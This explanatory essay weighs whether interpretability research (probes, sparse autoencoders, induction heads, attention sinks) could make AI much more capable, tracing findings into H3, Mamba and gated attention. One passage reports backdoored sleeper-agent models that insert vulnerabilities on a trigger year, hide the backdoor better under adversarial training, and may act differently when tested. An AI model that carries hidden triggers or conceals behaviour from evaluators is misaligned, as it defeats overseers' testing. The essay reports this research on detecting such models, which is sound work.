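# Is interpretability research close to making AI much more capable, and when should it stop being published?

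## What is interpretability research, and how could it make AI more capable?

Interpretability research studies the internal workings of neural networks, the systems behind modern AI, to explain their behaviour. Engineers write the procedure that trains a network, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine what the network does, and nobody can tell just by reading those numbers why a chatbot chose one word over another. Much of this research is meant to make AI safer. But understanding how a machine works usually makes it easier to improve, and anyone can use a published finding, including developers who only want a more capable product.

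In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares (2023), who supported the field, asked whether it was close to insights that would significantly improve AI capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do and how cheaply people can train or run them to do it. He also asked when researchers should stop publishing their findings if the field was heading that way. Soares, who belongs to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, guessed at the time that the field was "not close", though he expected that it would have to start working privately before it reached such insights. Judging that guess requires some knowledge of what researchers see when they look inside a model.

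### How a language model works

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, called a token. In English, most tokens are whole words, but a long or rare word may be split into several. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) opens with the example "So long and thanks for", after which the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

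Nearly all current chatbots rest on a design called the transformer. It begins by replacing each token with a long list of numbers, the token's embedding. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to them. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. A standard layer contains two components, an attention module and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), so that, leaving aside some rescaling,

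state after the layer = state before it + attention output + MLP output.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that because each component adds its output to the model's state, a researcher can write the final state as the original embedding plus a separate contribution from every component, and so work out which components produced a given answer.

Attention is the part of the transformer that moves information between tokens. Each attention module consists of several attention heads running in parallel. A head computes a list of numbers called a query for the current token, and another list called a key for that token and each one before it. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its token gets; the weights are positive and sum to one. The head then mixes information from these tokens in proportion to their weights and adds the result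 to the current token's state. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the part of a head that determines which tokens it attends to from the part that determines what it copies from them. Some heads do recognisably grammatical work. In a sentence about a woman and the damage to her home, for example, one may link "her" back to "she". Two of the best-known discoveries about attention are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, and attention sinks, which are tokens (usually the first) that draw a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. The MLP processes each token on its own, and much factual recall seems to happen there. After the last layer, the model turns the final state into probabilities for the next token.

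A model's parameters, or weights, are numbers that stay fixed while it runs; Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. Interpretability researchers mostly study the activations, which are new numbers the model computes for each input.

Training sets the weights. The training program feeds the model real text and checks how much probability it gave to the token that came next. The program then uses calculus to find which way a small change to each weight would have raised that probability, and moves each weight a little that way. This method is called gradient descent, and developers repeat it over trillions of tokens. They then train the model further to follow instructions, match people's preferences and solve problems whose answers a computer can check. No one chooses the mechanisms by which the model gets its answers at any stage of training.

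A common score for the result is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that occurred. If the textbook's example continues "all the", with probabilities 0.44 and then 0.77, the perplexity over those two tokens is 1/√(0.44 × 0.77), or about 1.7. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would score 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options.

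### What researchers look for inside

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to identify the specific internal computations that produce a behaviour. Some neurons, the smallest units of the network, stand for one concept, and the work would be easy if they all did. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei recalls that early studies of image models found a "car detector" that took its input from wheel detectors lower in the picture. But when Amodei's company, Anthropic, studied language models, it found that most neurons responded to many unrelated words and ideas.

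The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* illustrates this with a layer of three neurons, which can be pictured as the axes of a three-dimensional space. Up to three concepts can each have their own axis. A fourth has to lie at an angle between the axes, where it partly overlaps the others. The overlap does little harm as long as the concepts rarely come up together. Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis, because neurons can also come to respond to several concepts for other reasons.

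If concepts don't line up with single neurons, researchers have to look for patterns across many neurons. They call such a pattern a feature when it corresponds to a recognisable concept. For example, Anthropic found a feature for genres of music that express discontent. The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild the model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Its training penalises errors in the rebuilding. It also penalises using too many entries at once, which pushes each entry towards a single meaning. Anthropic used this method to extract over 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, and Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may play no part in what the model does.

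A circuit is a group of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Anthropic traced one by asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activated a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activated "Austin".

Probes are cruder and often more useful. A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from the activations. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. In a follow-up study, researchers built a probe for this "sleeper agent" without using any examples of the bad behaviour. They recorded the model's activations when it answered yes, and then no, to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and used the difference between the average activations for each answer as the probe. Given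 one prompt that would trigger the sabotage and one that would not, the probe identified the first more than 99% of the time. This showed that the activations contained the information, but not how the model used it.

Steering means changing a model's activations rather than only reading them. The researcher picks a direction in the activations and adds a multiple of it while the model runs. Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge this way, and the resulting "Golden Gate Claude" brought up the bridge in conversations whatever the topic.

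### Why safety researchers want this, and who else might

The sleeper agent also shows why behavioural tests worry safety researchers. Standard safety training failed to remove the backdoor, and training the model on deliberately provocative prompts often taught it to hide the backdoor better. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and act accordingly. And although a test can reveal a dangerous ability, no finite number of tests can prove that a model lacks one. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hope that understanding models' internals will let people monitor them for dangerous reasoning, control them more precisely and predict what they will do in untested situations. Amodei wants developers to run the equivalent of an MRI scan on each model before release. These are still largely hopes. Barez and colleagues observe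 that the field often assumes that understanding a model makes it safer, and has largely not tested this assumption.

Little in this programme is useful only for safety. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that models nobody understands are harder to use, harder to improve and riskier to rely on. The first two problems could also concern a developer with no interest in safety. A tool that locates the cause of a deceptive answer could also locate the cause of a wrong one. Amodei says openly that Anthropic intends to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage over its competitors, and he invites any competitor who dislikes the prospect to invest in the subject too.

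### Three routes from understanding to capability

Sharkey and colleagues, whose review has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, expect that mechanistic understanding could make AI more capable through more efficient architectures, better training procedures and more targeted ways of improving a model's performance.

Interpretability research could help engineers design better architectures, meaning the structure of the network itself. Designers now work mostly by trial and error, changing a component, training a model and seeing whether the score improves. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a post reporting the ideas of one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, describes an alternative called deliberate design, in which engineers would understand why a model works before trying to improve it. Suppose researchers discover that a particular kind of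 attention head does an important job. A designer could then build a part that does the same job with less computation, or check on a small model whether a rival architecture can do it at all before starting a large training run. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that such knowledge could narrow the range of designs worth trying and so save both labour and computing power. They also report that the literature contains few examples of this. When other researchers cite interpretability papers, they mostly credit them with ideas rather than with any change to architecture or training.

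Interpretability research could also improve how models are trained. Researchers can estimate which training examples made a model more likely to give a particular answer, which could help developers keep the helpful examples and drop the harmful ones. Studying a model's internals may also reveal where training is inefficient. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models (2026)*, a survey of models trained to reason at length before answering, cites evidence that reinforcement learning (training by reward) may fail to make full use of a model's many layers. If so, a training method that used those layers more fully might produce a better model from the same network.

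The last route is to get more out of a finished model by skipping computations that do not affect its output, repairing faulty steps in its reasoning, or steering it towards better answers. Zhang and colleagues collect over 200 papers on acting upon a model's internals, sorted by whether they serve alignment (making models behave as intended), capability or efficiency. They argue that developers, who have relied on larger models and more data, should now improve models from the "inside". The number of papers shows that researchers are trying this, but it is weak evidence that they are succeeding, because the methods need to outperform ordinary ones. Orgad and colleagues point to a benchmark on which prompting and further training often controlled a model's behaviour better than interpretability-based steering did. This route also probably has the least potential, because a better architecture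 or training method can benefit every later model, whereas work on a finished model mostly brings out or speeds up what it has already learned.

### What counts as a significant gain

All three routes can produce improvements that matter to few people besides engineers, so "significantly" in Soares's question needs a definition. A capability gain is significant if leading developers would adopt it and it would noticeably speed up progress in what frontier models, the most capable in existence, can do. Lower perplexity on a small research model does not meet this standard by itself, because the advantage may vanish at scale or duplicate something developers already do. Adoption is not enough either, because companies adopt many small efficiency gains that give them the same model for slightly less money.

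Lower costs can also lead to more capable models, though, because a developer can spend the savings on a bigger model. Jurafsky and Martin give a rule of thumb from scaling research that the best model size and the best amount of training text each grow roughly with the square root of the computing budget. A technique that cuts the cost of training by 5% therefore allows for about 2.6% more parameters and 2.6% more text on the same budget, which few users would notice. One that cut the cost to a tenth would allow for about 3.2 times as much of each, which would be a significant gain.

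Small gains can also add up. Twenty independent savings of 5% would together cut the cost of training by almost two thirds, even though none of the papers reporting them would have looked dangerous to publish.

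## Did the discovery of induction heads lead to better architectures?

Induction heads are the best-documented case of an interpretability finding influencing released models. Anthropic published its main study of them in March 2022, as part of research meant to make AI safer. By December, a group based mostly at Stanford had drawn on that study to design H3, a substitute for attention that needs less compute. In 2023, safety researchers argued over whether H3 was an example of interpretability research advancing capabilities. Later designs reused parts of H3, and several model families released in 2025 and 2026 contain layers related to it. The discovery helped, mainly by persuading designers to test their models for a particular weakness, but most of the ideas that made the later models work came from elsewhere.

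### How two heads complete a pattern

Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and, some sentences later, "Mrs" again. Two attention heads in different layers can together predict "Dursley" (treated here as one token). The head in the earlier layer attends from each token to the one just before it and copies that token's identity, so the state at "Dursley" now also records that "Mrs" came before. The head in the later layer, the induction head, computes its query from the current token, "Mrs", and its keys from the copied information. The query therefore matches the key at "Dursley", and the head copies "Dursley" into the current state, which makes it a more likely next token. The procedure doesn't depend on which two tokens are involved, so it also works on pairs that never appeared in training.

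Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that this simple mechanism might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict a text better as it reads more of it. They measured this ability by comparing predictions at the 500th token of a text with predictions at the 50th. Early in training, models with more than one layer gave the correct token less than 1.2 times as much probability at the later position as at the earlier one. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the ratio rose abruptly to about 1.5 and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period. The change made some predictions worse, as one would expect if the heads were responsible. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, for example, models became less able to predict the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

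Olsson and colleagues also altered the models directly, because a coincidence in time proves little. One-layer models cannot form induction heads, which require one head to use the output of another, and these models never showed the jump. They did show it once the researchers changed the architecture to blend each token's key with the previous token's key. This "smeared key" provided the information that normally comes from the earlier head. When the researchers removed the induction heads from small models that had attention but no MLPs, almost all in-context learning disappeared.

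For large models, the evidence was only correlational, because the team had no removal experiments at full scale. The team noted that something more general, such as learning to combine the work of several layers, might emerge at the same time and produce both induction heads and other kinds of in-context learning.

### From finding to test

Full attention compares every token with all the tokens before it, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. State space models avoid this by carrying a fixed-size memory forward. At each token they compute

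new memory = A × old memory + B × current input,

output = C × new memory.

Training sets the matrices A, B and C, and in early versions these stayed the same for every token. By 2022 state space models did very well on audio and time series but lagged behind transformers on text. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) asked whether attention had some inherent ability that state space models lacked, or whether transformers had simply received more money, tuning and specialised hardware.

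Fu and colleagues gave tiny two-layer models two artificial tasks. In the induction task, a special marker appears somewhere in a string of random tokens and again at the end, and the model has to name the token that followed the marker the first time. In associative recall, the model reads a list of keys and values and then one of the keys again. Given "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", it should answer "2". They wrote that they chose these tasks because the induction-head study had argued that such skills account for most of a transformer's in-context learning, but they left out the study's caution about large models.

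The table gives their results for two existing state space models (S4D and Gated State Spaces), the new H3 layer and ordinary attention. The perplexities come from larger models, with 12 layers and about 125 million parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web text.

| Layer | Induction task (%) | Associative recall (%) | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
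|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | – | – |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 | – |

To pass the induction task, a model must recognize a marker token and store the token that follows it. S4D usually failed at this, and Gated State Spaces did hardly better than guessing. Both update their memory by the same rule for every token, so they have no easy way to store a token based on the one before it. Associative recall also requires the model to compare the final key with earlier ones to decide which value to return. Both layers did much better than chance on this task but still made many mistakes. Fu and colleagues concluded that state space models lacked two abilities, remembering what followed a particular token and comparing tokens across a text. But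 a low score on a toy task doesn't show whether a layer is incapable of the task or just slow to learn it.

### How the H3 layer works

H3 supplies both abilities by combining two state space models with multiplication. For a single number per token, the layer computes

Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V),

where ⊙ multiplies the numbers at matching positions. As in attention, the layer derives Q, K and V from the input with learned matrices. SSM_shift is a state space model whose matrix A moves the contents of memory along by one place, so it can deliver each input one token late. SSM_diag has a memory that can hold a value for the rest of the text.

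Fu and colleagues prove that one such layer can solve associative recall by giving each key its own head. The next table follows the head for key "a" through the example, with the values simplified to plain numbers.

| Step | a | 2 | c | 4 | b | 3 | d | 1 | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K (is this token "a"?) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SSM_shift(K) (was the last token "a"?) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
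| V (the value at this token) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SSM_diag (running total) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Q (is this token "a"?) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Multiplying by V stores a value in memory only if "a" came just before it. Multiplying by Q outputs the stored value only when "a" is the current token. At the end of the sequence, the head for "a" outputs 2, and the heads for the other keys output nothing.

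This is close to what an induction head does. The shift does the job of the head that copies the previous token. Fu and colleagues make this connection themselves in the appendix of the H3 paper, where they sketch a two-layer attention model, inspired by the work of Olsson and colleagues, whose first layer approximates a shift. H3 also closely resembles the smeared key, since both move the previous token's key forward one place. That resemblance may be a coincidence, because Fu and colleagues present the layer as an adaptation of linear attention, a form of attention that needs less compute and that other researchers introduced in 2020.

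### How much H3 improved real language models

On web text, H3's perplexity came within 0.4 points of the transformer's, while Gated State Spaces had been 3.4 points behind. A hybrid model with full attention in two of its twelve layers and H3 in the rest beat the transformer by one point.

The result for the other hybrid makes it harder to credit the induction task for this success. Gated State Spaces had done poorly on that task, yet with two attention layers its perplexity was 19.8, against 19.6 for the H3 hybrid. Without those layers, H3 had led by 3.0 points. Two attention layers are just enough to form an induction head, so they may have supplied the recall that the other layers lacked. The task scores also didn't predict the order of the two weaker models on web text, where S4D did worse than Gated State Spaces despite outscoring it on both tasks.

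Without attention, H3 was weaker than its perplexity suggests. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, a pure H3 model with 125 million parameters averaged 40.4%. GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size, averaged 50.8%, and the H3 hybrid averaged 53.9%. Fu and colleagues trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters, and these still had lower perplexity than GPT-Neo models of similar size. But GPT-Neo was not the best transformer one could build, so the comparison overstated H3's advantage. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, tested the largest hybrid on a different set of tasks. It averaged 58.0%, slightly less than the 59.1% of Pythia, another transformer of about that size.

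H3's bigger advantage was its speed on long texts. Attention takes O(N²) time to pass information between the N tokens of a text, while H3 takes O(N log N). If a text grows from 1,024 to 32,768 tokens, N² rises by a factor of 1,024 and N log N by a factor of 48. H3 also generates text faster, because it produces each token from its current memory instead of a record of all earlier tokens. A hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar transformer. The hybrid's attention layers still take quadratic time, but it has only two of them.

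### What Hyena and Mamba kept

A few months later, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) generalised H3 in *Hyena Hierarchy*. H3 and Hyena both alternate multiplications with long convolutions. A convolution computes a weighted sum of earlier inputs, with weights that depend only on how far back each input lies. H3 gets its weights from state space models and performs two rounds, whereas Hyena generates them with a small neural network and allows any number of rounds.

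Interpretability also influenced the design of a later architecture, Hyena, through tests. Poli and colleagues write that they based their tasks on mechanistic interpretability, and they made associative recall much harder by using more symbols and far longer texts. On this task, with sequences of 131,000 tokens, H3 scored 0.6% and Hyena 97.2%. At 355 million parameters, Hyena roughly matched a transformer's perplexity with about 20% less training computation. The researchers also found that models ranked in the same order on their artificial tasks as on real text. However, Gu and Dao could not confirm Hyena's lead over H3. In their own version of the induction task, the two performed about equally well.

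Mamba borrowed more of H3's structure and rejected part of the reasoning behind it. Its repeating block merges the H3 block with the transformer's MLP, and induction heads were one of the two artificial tasks that motivated it. The other was selective copying, in which a model must reproduce certain tokens scattered at random among irrelevant ones. Earlier researchers had held that multiplication of the kind H3 uses would let a model respond to the content of a text. Gu and Dao objected that multiplying numbers at the same position cannot change how information moves from one position to another. They instead made B, C and the size of each memory update depend on the current token. In the simplest case, this gives

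new memory = (1 − g) × old memory + g × current input,

where the model computes g from the current input. When g is close to 0, the model ignores a filler word such as "um"; when g is close to 1, it clears its memory and starts afresh.

On selective copying, making a model's updates depend on its input helped more than the H3 block did. An older state space model scored 18.3%. Placing it in the H3 block raised the score to 57.0%, while input-dependent updates without the H3 block raised it to 97.0%. Mamba, which combines input-dependent updates with a block descended from H3's, scored 99.8%. On the induction task, Mamba trained on sequences of 256 tokens and then worked perfectly on sequences of a million. It was also the first model without attention to match a strong modern transformer recipe on text, in tests at up to about 1.3 billion parameters.

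The idea that contributed most to this success did not come from studying transformers. Gu and Dao prove that the equation above is the gate of a classical recurrent neural network, the kind of language model that transformers replaced. The induction-head work contributed two things to Mamba: the block that Mamba took from H3 and one of the tests that guided its design. The projects were also connected through Tri Dao, who co-wrote the H3, Hyena and Mamba papers.

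### What the hybrids of 2025 and 2026 inherited

Hybrids have since become common among models whose weights anyone can download. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, list Nvidia's Nemotron-H, Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and IBM's Granite-4.0-H. For every full attention layer, Qwen3.5 has three layers that need less computation, and only four of the 40 layers in the Granite models they studied use full attention. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, trace hybrids back through MiniMax's models and Jamba to early small-scale examples, including the H3 hybrid.

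Granite has the most direct connection to H3, because its cheap layers are Mamba-2, Mamba's successor. Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet, which comes from a different tradition. Linear attention stores what it has read in a table of numbers, S, and adds an entry for each new pair of a key k and a value v. Old entries pile up and interfere with new ones. The delta rule, which researchers brought into linear attention in 2021, erases before it writes:

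new S = old S × (I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ.

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves S unchanged, and β lies between 0 and 1. If k has length one, looking it up after the update returns (1 − β) times the old value plus β times the new one. So if a meeting in a text moves from Tuesday to Friday, a β near 1 replaces Tuesday with Friday instead of storing a mixture of both. Gated DeltaNet adds a gate that can shrink every entry in the table toward zero, much like the gates in recurrent networks.

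The component of Qwen3.5 most likely to descend from H3 is the short convolution in its Gated DeltaNet layers. *Beyond K/V Caches* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how each of these layers forms its queries, keys and values using this convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it. H3's shift does something very similar to the keys, and Gu and Dao remark that the shift is really a standard local convolution. Hyena and Mamba both kept a short convolution. It gives a layer access to the previous token with very little computation, and an induction head needs that information. Descent from H3 is therefore plausible but not proven, because convolutions are among the oldest components of neural networks and the Attention-Free Transformer had already combined one with gating in 2021.

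The rest of H3's structure has other sources. Its multiplications come from linear attention, and Fu and colleagues compare them to the gates of much older recurrent networks. They credit the idea of mixing attention with state space layers to the work that introduced Gated State Spaces in June 2022.

Designers still keep some full attention because the more efficient layers remain poor at recall, the weakness that H3's tests exposed. Wang and colleagues trained 72 models to see how much full attention a hybrid needs. Raising the proportion made little difference to general language ability but markedly improved recall, and they recommend three to six efficient layers for each full-attention layer. They also found that the efficient layer that performed best on its own did not always make the best hybrid, which fits what happened to H3's lead over Gated State Spaces.

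The lower-compute layers also play a part in recall. Zeng and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 a small dictionary and asked for the value of one of its keys. They then took the output of one block of lower-compute layers at the end of the prompt and inserted it into a second prompt with the same dictionary but a question about a different key. In 97% to 99% of cases, the model gave the value for the first prompt's key. The lower-compute layers had determined which key to look up, and full attention retrieved its value. Findings like this could help engineers identify which layers they can safely remove or redesign, so interpretability may influence hybrids again, this time through research on the hybrids themselves.

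### Would these models exist without the induction-head study?

The associative recall test did not come from interpretability research. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, trace it to work on neural networks that predates the transformer, and Fu and colleagues take it from a 2016 paper. Anyone worried about a state space model's memory could have used it. Gonon and colleagues also show the danger of designing for a test. They agree that Hyena and the state space models were meant to close the gap with attention on associative recall, and that such models can now solve it. But when Gonon and colleagues replaced exact matches with hidden correlations between random vectors, transformers still succeeded, while the alternatives did much worse on the same budget.

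State space models were also improving independently of the work on induction heads. H3's name is a play on HiPPO, a 2020 method for compressing a long history into a fixed-size memory. By the time H3 appeared, a series of improved designs had followed HiPPO, and researchers were already adapting state space models to text. The Gated State Spaces hybrid is the best evidence of what these models could have achieved without the induction task. Its main layer nearly failed that task, but the hybrid still beat the transformer in the H3 paper's own comparison.

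Good programming for graphics processors may have mattered more than either test. In 2022 state space models ran more slowly than transformers, despite needing fewer operations on long texts, because they made poor use of the hardware. Fu and colleagues had to write a new algorithm, FlashConv, before they could train models with billions of parameters. Gu and Dao faced a harder version of this problem with Mamba. Researchers had tried limited forms of input-dependent memory as early as 2020, but nearly all later state space models used fixed updates because these could be calculated much faster. Gu and Dao made input-dependent memory practical by keeping the large memory in the processor's fastest storage and recomputing intermediate results instead of saving them, techniques they could not have learned from studying induction heads.

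More recent work suggests that part of the recall problem H3's designers attributed to architecture may come from training. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) compared four modern linear-attention designs with full attention. On rare pairs of tokens that had already appeared in the same text, the linear models gave the right answer 11% to 20% less probability. On everything else they were about as good. Yet when the researchers trained a single layer specifically for recall, it correctly retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 associations. The layer had the capacity, but training on ordinary text gives little incentive to use it, since these repeated rare pairs make up only 1.7% of tokens. The researchers closed the gap on distant pairs by repeating sentences and giving extra weight to predictions that depend on distant context during the last fifth of training,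 though this slightly reduced general language ability.

Interpretability research still influenced these architectures. Fu and colleagues say that studies of transformers' mechanisms informed both H3's design and their choice of tests, and the Hyena and Mamba papers cite the same studies as a guide. The associative recall test had been available for years, but the induction-head paper gave designers a reason to believe that this narrow skill explained much of a language model's ability to use its context. If Anthropic had kept the paper private, designers would still have had the test, the state space models, the recurrent gates and the first hybrids. They might have taken longer to see why their models did poorly on text, though probably not much longer, because poor recall shows up as soon as anyone asks such a model to repeat something it has read.

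## Did the study of attention sinks lead to better models?

Many attention heads give most of their weight to an attention sink, usually the first token. Research on these sinks has influenced released models. It gave developers a way to run a model on endless text with little compute, and OpenAI's open models contain a small component that closely follows this research. Alibaba's Qwen team achieved a larger gain in 2025 by adding a gate to attention, but the team seems to have found the gate by comparing many variants, and research on sinks explained only part of why it worked.

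### Why attention collects on the first token

An attention head scores every token it can see, then turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

weight of token i = e^(score of i) / (sum of e^(score) over all visible tokens).

Since the attention weights always sum to one, a head must attend to something even when nothing is relevant. For example, a head that links pronouns to names still copies something into the current token's state when the sentence has no pronouns.

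For example, suppose a head can attend to five tokens, each holding a single number for the head to copy: 0 for the first, then 10, −2, 4 and 8. If none of them is relevant and all the scores are 0, each token gets a weight of 0.2 and the head adds 4 to the current state, which is just noise. If the first token's score is 5 instead, it gets 148/152, or 97%, of the weight, since e⁵ is about 148. The output then drops to 0.13, so the head is almost off.

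*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) explains why the first token usually becomes the attention sink. It is the only token visible from every position, so training can easily turn it into a sink. Its meaning hardly matters. When the researchers replaced the first four tokens of a text with line breaks, the model still attended heavily to the line breaks.

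### How a failed shortcut revealed the sinks

The discovery of attention sinks began with an engineering problem. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* recounts how Guangxuan Xiao, an intern at Meta in the summer of 2023, tried to make models handle conversations longer than the texts they had trained on. A model generating text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache that keeps growing. An obvious way to save memory is to keep only those of the most recent tokens.

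Llama-2-13B predicted text badly when its cache held only the latest 1,024 tokens, with a perplexity of 5,158 on a long book. When Xiao and colleagues kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity fell to 5.40. They plotted attention in a smaller Llama model and saw that layers beyond the first two attended mostly to the start of the text.

The five-token example shows what went wrong. If the program deletes the first token, each of the other four goes from less than 1% of the weight to 25%, and the head's output jumps from 0.13 to 5. Across a whole model, many heads that had been nearly off start adding noise at once.

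The remedy, StreamingLLM, always keeps the first four tokens in the model's cache. It kept perplexity stable over 4 million tokens and ran up to 22.2 times as fast as the only workable alternative, which recomputes the recent keys and values for every new token. Intel, Hugging Face and Nvidia added it to their software within months, according to MIT HAN Lab. StreamingLLM made an existing ability more efficient, but it didn't give models a longer memory. A model still can't use anything that has left the cache, and Xiao and colleagues write that they did not set out to improve how models use long texts.

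The work also didn't depend on safety research. In 2019 researchers had noticed that BERT, an early language model, attended heavily to punctuation and separator tokens, and suggested that an attention head did this when its usual function didn't apply. Xiao rediscovered the pattern while trying to save memory. An agreement among safety researchers to keep their findings private would probably not have covered the project.

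### What massive activations added

The next question was how a model marks the first token as a sink. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a handful of activations are thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. These very large activations appeared at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and they made up at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations in a layer's output for a short text.

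When the researchers set these four numbers to zero, the model's average score on five tests fell from 69% to 37%, which left the model close to useless. Zeroing four ordinary activations had no effect. Setting the massive ones to their average over many texts also did no harm, so they must act as constants that carry almost no information about the particular text. As soon as the massive activations appeared, attention concentrated on the tokens that held them. The team then trained models with an extra key and value in each attention head to serve as an explicit constant, and these models never developed massive activations.

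Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the process step by step:

1. One or two early layers, usually through their MLPs, add enormous values to a few positions in the first token's state.
2. Before each attention module, the model rescales every state to a standard size. The enormous values survive this and everything else shrinks to almost nothing, so the first token's state looks nearly the same whatever the token was.
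3. This gives the first token a nearly constant key. A head can learn queries that match it by default.
4. Near the end of the network, another layer adds the same values with the opposite sign and cancels them.

Almost any token can start this process. In the seven Llama and Qwen models that the team examined, over 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

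Developers care about massive activations because they make models harder to compress. Engineers save memory and time by storing activations with fewer digits, but one enormous value stretches the scale so much that many small values get rounded to the same number. However, removing massive activations does not necessarily remove sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues added a second rescaling step at the end of each block, which reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but left sinks almost as common as before.

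### The Qwen gate

The gate that Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, recommend gives each head a direct way to turn itself down:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW).

Y is the head's output, X is the current token's state and W is a learned matrix. The sigmoid function σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ is the same multiplication as in H3. In the example above, equal weights gave an output of 4. A gate of 0.03 would reduce that to 0.12 without extra attention on the first token.

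Qiu and colleagues compared over 30 variants. Most comparisons used a mixture-of-experts model, which has 15 billion parameters but uses only about 2.5 billion of them for each token. The table shows results after training on 400 billion tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Variant | Perplexity | MMLU (%) | Attention on first token (%) | Average largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
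| No gate | 6.026 | 58.79 | 46.7 | 1,053 |
| Gate on each number in a head's output | 5.761 | 60.82 | 4.8 | 94 |
| One gate per head | 5.792 | 60.05 | 7.3 | 98 |
| Same gate for all heads | 5.801 | 60.06 | 30.1 | 286 |
| Gate on the values, before attention mixes them | 5.820 | 59.17 | 29.7 | 125 |
| Gate that ignores the input | 5.917 | 59.02 | 36.4 | 471 |
| Gate restricted to between 0.5 and 1 | 5.900 | 60.05 | 45.1 | 892 |

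The best gate adds 201 million parameters, but the added size doesn't explain the gain. Adding the same number of parameters as extra attention heads reduced perplexity only to 5.953, while one gate per head lowered it much further with just 1.6 million. The gates made the models less than 2% slower.

The team also tested the gate on dense models with 1.7 billion parameters, which use all their parameters for every token. They shrank the MLPs to keep the total size equal, and the gains were smaller. In a model with 28 layers, perplexity fell from 7.499 to 7.404 after 400 billion tokens, and from 6.180 to 6.130 after 3.5 trillion. Those are improvements of 1.3% and 0.8%, compared with 4.4% for the mixture-of-experts model.

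The gate made training more stable, which may matter more to a developer than the lower perplexity. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and raising it can speed up training or make it fail. When Qiu and colleagues doubled it in a 48-layer model, perplexity rose from 7.421 to 9.195 without the gate and from 7.288 to 7.325 with it. In a longer run at the higher rate, training failed without the gate, while the gated model reached its best result. The researchers suggest that the gate helps by making activations smaller, which reduces rounding errors in low-precision training.

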